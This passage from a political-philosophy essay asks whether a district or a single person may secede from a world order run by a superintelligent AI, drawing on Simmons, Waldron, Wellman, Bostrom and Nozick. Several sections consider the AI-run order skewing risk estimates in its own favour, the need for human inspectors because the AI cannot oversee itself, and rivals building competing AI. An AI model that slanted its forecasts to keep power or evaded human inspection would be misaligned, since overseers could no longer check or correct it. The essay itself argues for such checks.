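3. The order applies to the district's residents.
4. Seceding would breach their duty to comply.
5. Founding another just state would not make up for the breach.
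6. So the residents have a duty not to secede.

### A letter from Montana

Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, asks what it means for an institution to "apply" to someone. He imagines that a group in Montana founds an Institute for the Advancement of Philosophers, which finds philosophers jobs, supports them when unemployed, and distributes these benefits justly. He then imagines getting a letter from the Institute asking him to pay dues. He is a philosopher, so the Institute's rules cover him, but he doesn't think he has a duty to pay.

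He then imagines that society has forced all philosophers onto a reservation in Gary, Indiana, where the Institute enforces its rules with a squad of "hard-nosed Kantians". Someone born there has no duty to obey either, Simmons argues, because being born in a place isn't something a person does. An institution can require people to do their part only if they have done something to tie themselves to it, such as consenting or accepting substantial benefits. Otherwise, its justice gives them no more reason to support it than to support any other just institution. This is the particularity problem. If France and New Zealand are equally just, a natural duty doesn't seem to explain why a New Zealander owes anything special to New Zealand.

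Waldron answers by distinguishing insiders from outsiders. A father gives each of his five children an equal slice of cake, and a neighbour's child, watching over the fence, says that equal slices for everyone should include him. The father can fairly refuse if the neighbour has already served cake to the children on the other side, because the father's principle covers only his own children. Similarly, New Zealand's tax and welfare systems exist partly to treat the people of New Zealand fairly in relation to one another, so those people are insiders and must accept the systems' decisions. A Frenchman is normally an outsider and only has to avoid undermining the systems.

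Consent can't explain why outsiders have even that duty. In 1985, French agents bombed the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour. Waldron thinks French officials were wrong to obstruct the investigation afterwards, although they had never agreed to New Zealand's laws or benefited from them. The example is convincing, but it better supports a duty not to sabotage just institutions than a duty to obey them. *Waldron's Defence of the Natural Duty of Justice Revisited* (2007) makes the related objection that Waldron conflates the duty of justice with the duty not to harm.

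### When everyone is an insider

A world order seems to remove the particularity problem by making everyone an insider. If people must support all just institutions and only one exists, they know which one to support. But that doesn't explain why an institution can bind people by declaring that its rules cover them. *Philosophy 33*, a set of Pomona College course notes, suggests that Simmons would call Waldron's answer circular, because states make the principles that cover only their citizens and then appoint themselves to administer them. The order covers the district only because it disarmed the state that used to cover it.

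Waldron requires an institution to be effective as well as just, and there must be a good reason to recognise it instead of a rival. He thinks it is usually reason enough that a state is dominant and unchallenged, since people need to settle on one state. If there are serious rivals, greater power or popular support could decide between them.

By this test, the residents have reason to obey the order's courts today, but the fact that the order is dominant is no reason to keep it that way. If a company that owned one of a town's hospitals bought and closed the rest, patients would be right to use the remaining hospital and wrong to sabotage it, but they would still be free to build another.

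Waldron's reply to the Montana example also limits what the order can demand. The Institute runs its affairs fairly, but justice doesn't require anyone to help philosophers. If the Institute instead gave homeless people the help that justice requires, did so effectively and had no competitors, he thinks people might have a duty to send it money. By this standard, the order has a strong claim on residents for its courts and police, because justice requires somebody to settle disputes and prevent violence, but not for its lessons about the purpose of life.

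### Leaving is different from disobeying

A New Zealander who moves to France for good no longer has to do his part in New Zealand's institutions, and nobody thinks he did wrong by leaving. People can have a duty to comply with the institutions that apply to them without having a duty to make sure those institutions continue to apply. The order might have a law against secession, and people should often obey a just government's laws even when they disagree with them. But the law would need a justification beyond the duty to obey just institutions, such as protecting residents who want to stay.

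Unlike emigration, secession affects neighbours who want to keep the order's protection. Whether it wrongs them depends largely on how just the new state would be.

### Whether a second just state is enough

Waldron gives several reasons for having only one set of institutions in a territory. Rival enforcers would fight each other. Drivers must all use the same side of the road, although either side would be equally just. People can contribute more effectively to a large task if they know others are contributing too, and tax, property and welfare laws have to fit together.

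These are good reasons against having two governments rule the same streets, but not against having one on each side of a border. If the district's new government were just, its residents would still be complying with a just institution. Rawls's duty to establish just institutions wouldn't require them to found a new government if they already had a just one, but founding it needn't leave anyone under an unjust government.

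A Kantian could reply that two states without a common judge are in a state of nature with each other. But Kant thinks neighbours may be compelled to accept a common law because they can't be sure they are safe from one another. A superintelligent AI has little to fear from 400,000 people unless they might cause a catastrophe, while they have much to fear from it. Kant's reasoning therefore supports a treaty and an independent court to settle disputes, which the district has even more reason to want than the order does.

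*Kant, Political Justification and Unilateral Secession* draws a stricter conclusion. It argues that for Kant, rights to land are conclusive only within a political society, whose government is the land's "supreme proprietor". So a group can't rely on an independent right to its territory, and may secede unilaterally only if the society has dissolved into a state of nature. The old state's society may have dissolved when the order disarmed it, but the order's courts soon replaced it, so the district would be about twenty years too late to secede on this ground. An unattractive result of this theory is that a conqueror could defeat a claim to secede by setting up courts quickly.

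The number of secessions matters too. If every group of 400,000 people left, the world would have 20,000 states, and controlling an epidemic or catching a criminal who crossed borders could become very difficult. The first departure might do almost no harm to everyone else, but the ten-thousandth might do a great deal. It would be unfair for the district to claim a freedom that others couldn't share. It should therefore accept the common rules that would be necessary if many others followed, including cooperation against epidemics and a court whose rulings bind both sides.

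### Justice without a share in ruling

The argument against leaving also assumes the order is just. Waldron says most people think an institution is just only if it is democratic, meaning it settles disagreements about justice by some form of voting among everyone subject to it. An AI could meet this condition if it only enforced an elected legislature's laws, but not if it made the final decisions itself.

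Defenders of the order might appeal to Rawls's allowance for institutions that are as just as anyone can reasonably expect. That allowance makes sense for a country too poor or too badly damaged by war to hold a fair election. But a superintelligent AI could easily organise elections for 6 billion adults and carry out the results, so failing to do so would be a choice. A better defence is that democracy matters only for its results and that the AI gets better ones. People who accept this can still call the order just, but they cannot rely on Waldron's account of justice in political power.

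If the order is unjust because its residents have no say, they have a duty to help establish something better. If the AI blocked reform, a small democratic state might be the only just institution they could create, and the duty of justice would then support secession. Even Simmons accepts that people should help form just institutions when it isn't too inconvenient.

### Rescue when nobody needs help

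The duty to rescue could justify a state in coercing people, and it might also give them a duty to stay. Wellman argues in *Samaritanism and the Duty to Obey the Law* that without a state, even decent people would fight over what the rules require. Criminals would have less to fear, and victims would sometimes punish the wrong person or punish too harshly, which would start feuds.

In *Is There a Duty to Obey the Law?* (2005), his debate with Simmons, Wellman treats obedience as each person's fair share of the work of rescuing compatriots from these dangers. *Samaritanism and Political Obligation* retells his example of a group who need a bus to escape. Alice, Beth and Carolyn each have part of one, and a mechanic may take the parts without their consent to assemble the bus and save everyone.

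If a finished bus is already waiting with a seat for everybody, however, the mechanic no longer needs Alice's part, so he may not take it. Similarly, an AI-governed order whose machines do nearly all the work needs neither labour nor taxes from the district, and nobody elsewhere would be in greater danger if the district stopped providing them. The residents would still have to refrain from attacking people or sheltering attackers.

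The order might still need human voters and inspectors to keep the AI within its limits, because the AI can't safely oversee itself. The district has only about 0.005% of the world's adults, so losing its votes would hardly matter. But if everyone who distrusts the AI left, the order would lose its most motivated inspectors. An independent district could still send inspectors if the order admitted them.

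In *Fair Play, Reciprocity, and Natural Duties of Justice*, Klosko (2020) objects that theories of natural duty leave out what people owe in return for benefits, such as the district's medicine. But Simmons observes that serious debts of gratitude typically involve compensating someone for a sacrifice or loss, and an AI that can easily treat 400,000 people has sacrificed very little.

The duty to rescue also applies across borders. Maltais, in *Political obligations in a sea of tyranny and crushing poverty*, accepts that theories like Wellman's require well-ordered states or their members to help needy outsiders. So if the order argues that the residents must stay because people have a duty to rescue one another, it can't threaten to abandon sick residents who leave, because it would have the same duty to treat them after independence.

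Simmons would resist a duty to stay even if leaving made the world less fair. According to *Authority Plurality and Anarchist Scepticism*, he accepts that people have duties of distributive justice but thinks the requirement to respect autonomy defeats them. That is hard to accept if respecting one person's autonomy means that another person dies. The most serious objection to leaving therefore comes from people inside the district who never chose independence.

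### Children not yet born, and other minds

Letting residents return to the order and sending seriously ill children there for treatment would protect many of the people alive at independence. But at about 5,600 births a year, some 560,000 people, more than live in the district now, would be born there over the following century, and none of them could have voted on independence.

It's hard to say that secession would harm people born in the district later, because most of them would never have existed if it had stayed. Independence would affect who met whom and when they had children. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. A duty to provide just institutions avoids the problem because it concerns how institutions treat whoever lives under them. This duty would require the founders to let later generations reverse the decision, perhaps through a vote on rejoining every 25 years.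 Schools would also have to teach children honestly about life under the order.

The district might also create digital minds. If it got 100,000 advanced chips in the settlement and each ran ten minds, it would have a million of them, two and a half times its human population. Nobody knows whether such minds would be conscious, but if they could suffer, the founders' right to govern themselves wouldn't include a right to own them, just as the Confederacy's wish for independence gave it no right to keep slaves. Outsiders could reasonably insist on inspections and a ban on creating such minds until the district had laws to protect them. The order should accept inspections too, since it has far more chips.

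### Weltman's cosmopolitan test

In *A Cosmopolitan Instrumentalist Theory of Secession*, Weltman argues that a group may secede only if that makes the world better. His theory would take all these people into account at once, because it gives everyone equal moral worth wherever they live. He concedes that this isn't much of a right, since it disappears whenever secession would make the world less just. He also imagines the Montagues and Capulets sharing a miserable state that neither wants to secede from. If they would govern themselves better and give more to the poor after a split, one of them may even have a duty to leave.

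The theory protects people whom a majority might ignore. In Weltman's example of Quebec, the interests of First Nations who fear they would fare worse after independence can outweigh the majority's wish to leave. He also thinks his theory could easily include non-humans if political philosophers decided it should, and digital minds would be a natural extension.

It is hard to say what the theory implies for the district. If the residents really would lose 6 million years of life by seceding, that equals about six and a half hours for each of 8 billion people. An independent district might be worth more than that to everyone else, as a refuge or as a way to check whether the order governs as well as it claims, or it might be worth nothing. The order's AI would be the best forecaster available, but the order opposes secession. Under Weltman's theory, its forecast would bear on both whether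 the residents had any right to leave and whether leaving was wise.

The main objection is that the theory gives self-determination too little weight. Weltman relies on an argument by Laura Valentini to defend the theory's unwelcome implication that colonialism isn't wrong in itself. Valentini argues that if colonialism is wrong because it overrides individuals' wills, every government needs every citizen's consent, and if it is wrong because it overrides a group's will, individuals are no longer what ultimately matters. But a person's wish to live under institutions she accepts can matter without giving her a veto, and a group's wish can matter because its members share it.

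Weltman doubts that there is any stable compromise between self-determination and justice. He imagines secessionists who want to build an opera house with money that would otherwise save five million foreigners from starving. If justice should outweigh self-determination in this case, he thinks, there is as much reason for it to do so in every case. That doesn't follow, because self-determination could outweigh small losses of justice without outweighing five million deaths. Similarly, someone can keep a lunch date instead of doing a slightly more useful favour for a stranger, but should still break the date to save a life.

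### What the district's residents owe

If an elected legislature made the order's laws and the AI only enforced them, residents would owe the order considerable patience. They should ask for autonomy and accept losing some votes before they considered leaving. But they would not have to stay forever if they could found an equally just state and protect the people who didn't choose the new state. If the AI made the final decisions, residents would owe the order less patience, though they would still have to obey laws that protect other people.

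In either case, residents should keep obeying the order's courts and police after the referendum until their own are working, because an institution that can't yet do justice fails Waldron's test of effectiveness. Anyone whose trial has already begun in one of the order's courts should be able to finish it there.

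## Whether the danger to others defeats the right

Even if residents have no duty to stay, they could have a duty not to endanger everyone else by leaving. A defender of the order could argue that other districts would follow until no order was left, that the break-up would start wars, or that an independent district might build a rival AI or another weapon of mass harm. These objections need separate answers, because a district that could secede without risking war might still build such a weapon.

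### Whether exit would spread

Seven American states had claimed to leave the Union by the time Abraham Lincoln took office in March 1861. In his *Inaugural Address (1861)*, Lincoln called secession "the essence of anarchy". He argued that when a majority and a minority disagree, one must give way or the government ends. A minority that secedes instead sets a precedent that a minority of its own will later use. Four months later, he told Congress that no government could survive this principle of "disintegration", according to the National Park Service's *Secession Equals Anarchy*.

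He was partly right. After Virginia joined the Confederacy, its north-western counties broke away and became West Virginia in 1863. But neither Norway nor Sweden has broken up since they separated in 1905, so one secession doesn't always lead to more.

Lincoln's argument also supports an AI-governed order less than it supported the United States. He wanted minorities to give way to a majority restrained by a constitution and able to change easily as opinions change. He thought that rejecting majority rule of this kind led to anarchy or despotism, but that depriving a minority of a vital constitutional right would justify revolution. His reasons for minorities to give way would apply fully only if the AI enforced the laws of an elected legislature rather than making the final decisions itself.

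Secession could still be dangerous if it spread and the order needed nearly everyone's participation, as it might to control epidemics. Suppose, for illustration, that its disease monitoring works only if it covers at least 95% of the world's people. A thousand districts of 400,000 people each, or about 5% of the population, could then leave without harming anyone, but further departures would endanger everybody. This is a poor reason to stop the first district from leaving if districts that leave are still obliged to cooperate against epidemics.

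The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also warns that if countries let one local majority leave without interference, they may help create an international custom that permits any local majority to do so, with no impartial body to check whether it meets the conditions. A world order could control this precedent more easily than today's nearly two hundred states, because it could announce why it was letting the district go and hold later claimants to the same conditions.

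### Norway and Croatia

The risk of war varies greatly between secessions. Norway left Sweden peacefully, while Croatia's departure from Yugoslavia in the early 1990s helped set off a war that included mass killings. Croatia declared independence without committing to protect its Serb minority, many of whom remembered massacres of Serbs during the Second World War. Serbian leaders who wanted a larger Serbia could easily mobilise this minority.

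The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that existing theories of secession give too little weight to differences in risk. Choice theories give the right answer in low-risk cases such as Norway's secession from Sweden, where it would have been unreasonable to make the Norwegians prove that they had suffered a serious injustice. Remedial-right theories do better in high-risk cases, where a group that has suffered no serious injustice should settle for autonomy. The greater the risk, the worse the injustice has to be to justify secession, and even an extreme injustice might not justify a secession that would probably start a nuclear war.

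The district's risk of war is more like Norway's. The order has no rivals who might join in, the district couldn't fight it, and the order could retake the district without bloodshed. Violence is more likely between neighbours who voted differently. The district's leaders could reduce that danger by guaranteeing the rights of those who want to stay, as Croatia failed to do, and by letting the valley hold its own vote.

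The order could also make secession riskier by threatening to resist it, but its threats shouldn't count against the district here any more than they do in judging whether the district can govern itself. The danger counts more if it comes from people neither side controls.

### Whether risk cancels a right or outweighs it

A choice theorist could say that a group whose departure would start a war still has a right to leave, but that preventing the war matters more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the remedial theorist's reply, which is that a high risk of mass violence "undercuts" the right, so that the group doesn't have one:

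1. A group has a claim-right to secede only if others have a duty not to interfere.
2. If a secession would probably cause massive violence, and the group isn't suffering serious injustice, others have no such duty and may even be obliged to interfere.
3. So the group has no claim-right to secede.

The entry also argues that Wellman would be inconsistent to disagree. He says that a group that can't govern itself has no right to secede, so it seems arbitrary for him to say that a group whose departure would start a regional war has a right that is merely outweighed.

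Wellman could reply that a group gains its claim to territory partly by being able to govern it, so a group without that ability never had a claim. On his theory, being harmless to outsiders isn't part of what gives a group its claim. The numbered argument isn't decisive either, because a duty not to interfere could exist and still be outweighed by a more urgent duty. The entry treats the choice between the two views as a basic, unresolved theoretical question.

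Whether the danger outweighs the right to secede or cancels it affects what the order would owe people it prevented from leaving. In an example by Joel Feinberg, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a stranger's cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. He does nothing wrong, but he should pay for the furniture, because the emergency outweighed the owner's rights without cancelling them. No theory of secession seems to draw this parallel, but by the same reasoning, if the danger only outweighs the district's right, the order should compensate the residents, give them as much autonomy as is safe, and try to reduce the danger so that they can leave later. If the danger cancels the right, the order doesn't owe them any of this because of that right, and could leave the danger in place forever.

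Neither view permits the order to use unlimited force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a state may not be justified in using force against a group even if the group has no right to secede. Having the right also doesn't by itself entitle a group to fight for it. Just war theory usually reserves force for remedying very serious injustices or exercising very important rights, and requires the harm to be proportionate. If the danger merely outweighs the district's right, it also seems that the order may take only the control that the danger requires, so it could close a weapons laboratory but not take over the schools. Counting casualties would be a bad way to judge proportionality here, because an AI could end the district's self-government without hurting anyone.

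The outweighing view fits the district's case better, because the order controls much of the danger. According to the encyclopedia, Buchanan's latest work makes the right to secede depend on whether existing institutions can reduce the risks. Under a world order, those institutions would belong to the order itself, so it shouldn't defeat a claim by citing a danger it could easily remove.

### Four responses to secession from a world state

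Pavković (2015), in *Can a World State Remove the Threat of Nuclear Annihilation?*, considers a world government without a superintelligent AI. He starts from the political theorist Luis Cabrera's worry that global institutions built quickly to protect people from nuclear war may provoke secession and then repress it, making many people less safe than before. Pavković finds four responses to this worry in the work of other writers.

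Under James Yunker's proposal, members of a Federal Union of Democratic Nations could secede freely and would keep their own armed forces and nuclear weapons. Pavković objects that fighting might break out inside a member country between supporters and opponents of leaving the Union. Yunker would let the Union intervene to save lives once it is stable, perhaps thirty or forty years after its founding, and it could then end up suppressing a secession. The proposal also wouldn't quickly reduce the nuclear danger. The AI-governed order wouldn't face the nuclear problem, since it could let the district go without giving it any weapons.

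Amitai Etzioni ranks people's right to live above national sovereignty, and would let a Global Safety Authority use lethal force against states that refuse to give up nuclear weapons. He doesn't discuss leaving the Authority, but Pavković infers that the Authority could also use force to stop states from leaving. Pavković objects that using force might start a nuclear exchange, and doubts that anyone can justify killing people to remove a merely possible danger. A superintelligent AI might avoid both problems by disarming people without bloodshed, but Etzioni's ranking would justify this only if the district threatened people's lives.

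Jonathan Schell proposes that all states abolish nuclear weapons but keep the ability to rebuild them quickly as a deterrent. If a state "seceded" by breaking the agreement, the others would rearm, so it would gain no military advantage. Pavković objects that a state facing defeat in a conventional war might use nuclear weapons anyway. That suggests the world order should make a credible promise not to invade the district, since people who expect to be conquered have more reason to build a terrible weapon.

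Alexander Wendt would make secession a crime. He assumes that a group that leaves a world state wants to recover the right to wage war. His world state would recognise everyone's national identity, and its citizens would also think of themselves as one community. Pavković replies that such people could still divide over how to live, for example over whether to keep people alive on machines. If the world state attacked one side because the dispute was disrupting its work, that side might secede in self-defence, and calling this a crime wouldn't stop it. Pavković's example is close to the district's medical dispute with the order. Wendt's reason for treating secession as a crime wouldn't apply to residents who gave up any right to wage war.

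### The vulnerable world hypothesis

A peaceful district could still be dangerous because of what someone there might build. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation inventing it. As an example, he imagines a world in which nuclear weapons were easy to make from everyday materials, so any angry student could destroy a city.

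The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that are highly illegal;
- there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when countries' vital interests are at stake;
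- people's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance.

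If the hypothesis is true, everyone's survival might depend on an AI-governed order. Bostrom suggests that people who value living in a sovereign state may reasonably prefer a world government if the alternative is as terrible as a nuclear holocaust. But he says almost nothing about the disadvantages of world government and mass surveillance, and warns readers not to infer that those disadvantages are small.

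He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction if it were easy, whatever the punishment. At one in a million, the order would have about 8,000 such people among its subjects, and the district would have roughly a one-in-three chance of containing at least one. These people would exist whether or not the district left, but independence would change who watches them and what they can get hold of. If the district policed itself well and had no access to the most dangerous technology, leaving might add very little risk. But if a single person could kill billions, the district's small size wouldn't make it safe.

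### How quickly others catch up with the leader

The chance that an independent district would build dangerous AI depends partly on how quickly other developers can match the most advanced one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had lagged the best closed models by four months on average since January. Epoch AI used an index that combines many tests, and its earlier estimate was three months. For cybersecurity, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports a lag of four to seven months for recent open models, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

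Such figures may make the followers look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American evaluation in which a leading open-weight model did much worse than the best American systems on offensive cyber tasks. That result is consistent with the estimates in months, since the leaders can gain a lot in a few months when they are improving quickly.

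All this evidence comes from a world where rival companies can buy chips, hire researchers and learn from one another's work. A world order could prevent most of that, and a district of 400,000 people would probably be much more than four months behind. But the short lag suggests that developers can follow a leader quickly if nobody stops them, so the order's monopoly might depend on its control of chips and knowledge, which independence would weaken. Even a large lead might not protect the order's subjects, because a weapon years out of date can still kill people who have no defence against it.

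### A risk that only the order can estimate

Suppose, using invented figures, that a district that secedes has a one-in-a-million chance, over its whole existence, of causing a disaster that kills all 8 billion people. Multiplying the two numbers gives 8,000 expected deaths. If a thousand districts seceded and their risks were independent, the chance of disaster would be about one in a thousand, and the expected deaths would be about 8 million.

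| Chance that one district kills everyone | Expected deaths if one leaves | Expected deaths if 1,000 leave |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 8 | 8,000 |
| One in a million | 8,000 | About 8 million |
| One in 10,000 | 800,000 | About 760 million |

If the risk is one in a billion, it would be hard to justify keeping 400,000 people under a government they reject. If it is one in 10,000, the expected deaths are twice the district's population, and refusing secession seems right even if the order had treated the residents badly. The middle estimate, one in a million, is harder to judge. A person accepts about that risk of death by driving a few hundred kilometres, but drivers choose to take it, and a car crash doesn't endanger everyone on Earth.

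No district has ever left such an order, so nobody could tell from experience which row is right. The order's AI might be the only forecaster that could. If the risk is low, the encyclopedia's argument favours choice theory, and the district's 60% of all adults would probably be enough. If the risk is high, the district needs a serious grievance, and its present one is incomplete. The order could therefore in effect choose which theory applies by choosing the risk estimate.

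It might also be honestly mistaken. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003, saying that it had weapons of mass destruction. United Nations inspectors hadn't found any and wanted more time. After the invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles.

A fair estimate would have to include the danger of keeping everyone under one ruler. If the order has some chance of failing everywhere at once, or of turning on its subjects, an independent district might make that slightly less likely, or allow some people to survive if it happened. Reducing the chance that everyone dies by one in a million would exactly offset the risk in the middle row.

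As with its claims about the old state, the order should have to give reasons that independent people can check. It could also publish estimates of the danger for many similar districts before any of them asked to leave. If its estimate for one district rose sharply after a referendum, it would have to explain what else had changed.

### Independence with inspectors

The two sides might not need to agree on the number if they could remove most of the danger. The district could ban advanced AI and weapons of mass harm, limit how much computing power anyone there may own, and let inspectors verify that it complies. In return, the world order would leave everything else to the district. People who secede because they want humans to govern them would still get most of what they wanted, although they would have to import drugs that only advanced AI can design.

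Such limits are compatible with sovereignty. Costa Rica abolished its army after a civil war in 1948. Austria regained its independence in 1955 under a treaty that forbade it to have nuclear weapons or unite with Germany. It declared permanent neutrality and joined the United Nations the same year. The Åland Islands have been demilitarised since 1856, but they are an extensively autonomous part of Finland. Austria, unlike Åland, has final authority over everything the restrictions don't cover.

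In 1931, the Permanent Court of International Justice considered a planned customs union between Austria and Germany. The Italian judge Dionisio Anzilotti thought that a state stays independent however burdensome its treaty obligations are, unless they place it under another state's legal authority. By that test, a district could accept a treaty with a fixed list of banned equipment and stay independent. It would lose its independence if the treaty let the order overrule it whenever the order judged something dangerous, because the order could then control schools or elections by calling them a threat.

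The danger determines how intrusive the inspections would have to be. Bostrom thinks that licensing, background checks and close monitoring of a few suppliers could give partial protection against some biological risks. For a weapon that anybody could make at home, he thinks states would need to watch everyone. He imagines a "high-tech Panopticon" in which each person wears a device with cameras and microphones. AI reviews the recordings and alerts human officers to suspicious activity. At $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of world GDP, or $56 million a year for the district alone.

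The district could afford that, but if the order ran the system, it would hear every cabinet meeting through its AI and know how people intended to vote. The residents would be independent in little more than name. They would keep more control if their own officials ran the system and the order's inspectors only tested whether it worked, though they would have no more privacy from their own government. Some might reasonably prefer to stay in the order as an autonomous district.

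Even limited inspections can become a cover for spying. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's government. To guard against this, the district could insist on human inspectors, choose half of them itself, and restrict them to simple instruments that both sides had examined. The treaty should also limit what the order may do after a violation. If inspectors found a hidden computing centre, the order could remove the chips and leave. Otherwise, everyone in the district could lose their independence because one criminal had hidden computers in a warehouse.

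### Limits that only one side accepts

The order would itself keep AI that is far more powerful than anything it banned in the district. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar inequality. It recognises five states as nuclear powers, while the other members accept inspections and promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the treaty commits its members to sharing peaceful nuclear technology and negotiating in good faith towards disarmament. More than fifty years later, none of the five has disarmed, and many of the other members regard this as a broken promise.

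Etzioni's plan is unequal for a worse reason. As Pavković notes, it exempts Russia, the United States and possibly some other powerful states, on pragmatic grounds, from forcible disarmament. It may be wise not to attack a country that could destroy the world in response, but that power doesn't give the country a right to its weapons.

The order could argue more fairly that every additional owner of a dangerous technology adds to the risk. Two superintelligent AIs might race or fight each other, so it can make sense to forbid a second even if nobody can safely give up the first. This would justify banning rival AIs in the district, but not exempting the order from inspection, because inspecting an AI doesn't create another one. If outsiders can't trust the district without checking its computers, they have even more reason to check a system that could disarm the whole world. Human inspectors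 might not understand everything they saw, but they could at least count chips and look for weapons aimed at the district.

The residents should accept the ban even if the order refuses to admit inspectors, because they have no right to build something that could kill everyone. But they shouldn't have to accept the order as the only judge of whether they have complied. A joint panel could decide that, with members neither side could dismiss.

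## One person leaving alone

One person leaving the order would be unlikely to endanger anyone. The city resident also asks for no land and wouldn't make her neighbours live under a new government. Her claim therefore looks easier to grant than the district's, yet most theories of secession give her no right to secede.

Individual secession is most awkward for choice theorists. Harry Beran bases the right to secede on individual freedom but gives that right only to territorial majorities. If 180,000 voters may leave because each is free to choose her associates, it isn't obvious why one person with the same freedom has to stay.

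### The right to ignore the state

In his 1850 chapter *The Right to Ignore the State*, the philosopher Herbert Spencer argues that a single person may leave a state. He holds that people may do whatever they like as long as they leave others equally free, and that someone who gives up the state's protection and stops paying for it takes away nobody else's freedom. He imagines A, B and C discussing whether to hire an agent. If A and B agree but C refuses, they can't fairly make C a party to the contract, and he thinks the same is true of three million people.

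Spencer also ridicules the idea that elections supply the missing consent. On that view, a man who voted for the winner consented by choosing him, one who voted for the loser consented by taking part, and one who stayed at home consented by not protesting. By the same reasoning, the district's 60,000 non-voters would count as supporters of whichever side won.

The weak point in Spencer's argument is his claim that a person who withdraws is merely "passive". A hermit might be passive, but a city resident uses the streets, makes noise and can infect people on a train. Spencer conceded that his principle would produce anarchy in a "thoroughly vicious community", and he expected people to adopt it only as their morals improved. He left the chapter containing the argument out of the 1892 edition of his book. The anarchists who reprinted the chapter in 1913 said he had never answered its arguments.

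### Changing governments without moving

In *Panarchy*, De Puydt (1860) proposed that people should be able to change governments without moving house. Each town would open a Bureau of Political Membership, where residents would fill in a form naming the kind of government they wanted. A republican could live next door to a monarchist, each obeying and paying for a different government. Ordinary courts would settle disputes between them, much as they would between people from two peaceful neighbouring countries, and something like a federal government would handle matters affecting everyone in an area. People would have to sign up for at least a year, so that they couldn't bankrupt a government by leaving on a whim.

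Estonia tried something similar on a small scale. A 1925 law let national minorities of at least 3,000 people enrol on a register, elect a council, tax their own members and run schools for them, wherever in the country they lived. The German and Jewish minorities did so.

But panarchy wouldn't have helped a person on her own. Governments cost money, so de Puydt says that anyone with too few supporters to pay for their ideal state must join an existing one until they find more.

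### Refusing to join

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) imagines a place without a state, where most people pay one dominant company to protect them. A few "independents", perhaps only one, refuse to join. They enforce their own rights and sometimes punish the company's clients.

Nozick argues that the company may stop an independent from punishing its clients by unreliable or unfair methods. But the ban leaves the independent less able to defend himself, so the clients must compensate him. The cheapest way is usually to protect him against the clients, at a reduced price if he can't comfortably afford the full one. Nozick compares this to forbidding an epileptic to drive. Those who forbid it owe him only what he needs for taxis beyond the money he saves by not running a car. Once the company protects everyone, Nozick thinks, it has become a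 state without violating anyone's rights.

The argument would give a superintelligent AI a lot of power. Nozick says nobody has a right to use a "relatively unreliable procedure" to decide whether to punish someone. If the AI's accuracy set the standard, no human court would meet it, and an independent district couldn't try a visiting thief. A fixed standard of fairness would avoid this problem, just as a fixed threshold means the district doesn't have to govern as well as the order does.

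Nozick also thinks the company has no right to interfere when two independents are both satisfied with their own way of settling a quarrel. This suggests one reason a group might gain more by leaving than an individual would. Two people who leave together can settle disputes between themselves, and a district that leaves can have its own courts. But all of the city resident's disputes would be with people still in the order.

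Critics doubt that compensation is enough. Varden (2009) argues in *Nozick's Reply to the Anarchist* that it can't remedy infringing the procedural rights of people who never consented. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* adds that Nozick never considers how much compensation the dominant agency owes a reliable rival that it closes for not sufficiently proving its reliability. An honest person who can't convince the order that she is harmless would have the same complaint.

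### Withdrawing with one's land

A. John Simmons defends a Lockean view on which states get their territory from landowners who consent to join. An owner who never consented therefore keeps her land as well as her natural rights, and she may take the land with her when she withdraws, even if that leaves a gap in the state's territory.

In 1970 Leonard Casley, a farmer in Western Australia who objected to limits on his wheat sales, declared that his farm had seceded. Australia never recognised his "Principality of Hutt River". A court eventually ordered him and his son to pay about A$3 million in tax, and the principality dissolved itself in 2020. Simmons's theory would give a farmer like Casley a stronger claim to secede, provided he had never consented to Australian rule.

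A farmer who withdrew from a world order, taking their land with them, would be surrounded by its territory. Nozick considers someone whose enemy buys all the land around him, and asks "exit to where?" He thinks property rights are limited so that owners can't trap a person this way, so the farmer would presumably have a right to cross the order's land. Simmons's argument about land doesn't help a city resident who claims no territory.

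### Whether one exit would break the state

Christopher Wellman can reply that a state can do its essential jobs only if it rules everyone in its territory. If one person may opt out, so may everyone else, and then the state couldn't keep the peace. A capable district can take over those jobs when it leaves, but one person can't. On this view, a majority may leave because it can use its freedom without leaving anyone unprotected, not because majorities have a special moral status.

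Part of this reply depends on the cost of government. Human police could not remember which of a thousand legal codes each driver had chosen. A superintelligent AI could apply a different code to each person at almost no cost, so even a government with a single subject would be affordable. This would work well for rules that mainly affect the person who chose them, such as rules about which drugs she may take.

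Personal legal codes would work badly when people came into conflict. Suppose one woman's code allows loud music until two in the morning and her neighbour's requires silence from ten. Even if the AI administered both codes perfectly, it would still have to decide whether she may play music at midnight. If each of the order's 8 billion subjects had a personal code, there would be about 32 billion billion pairs of people whose codes might clash. The AI would need a principle for settling those clashes, and that principle would be a law common to everyone. Nobody could have a right to opt out of it, because anyone with that right could ignore every ruling she disliked.

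Wellman's reply therefore still holds, but it justifies much less. The order could insist on common rules about violence, infection, property and noise, but it could no longer claim that letting one person choose her own medicine would make government impossible.

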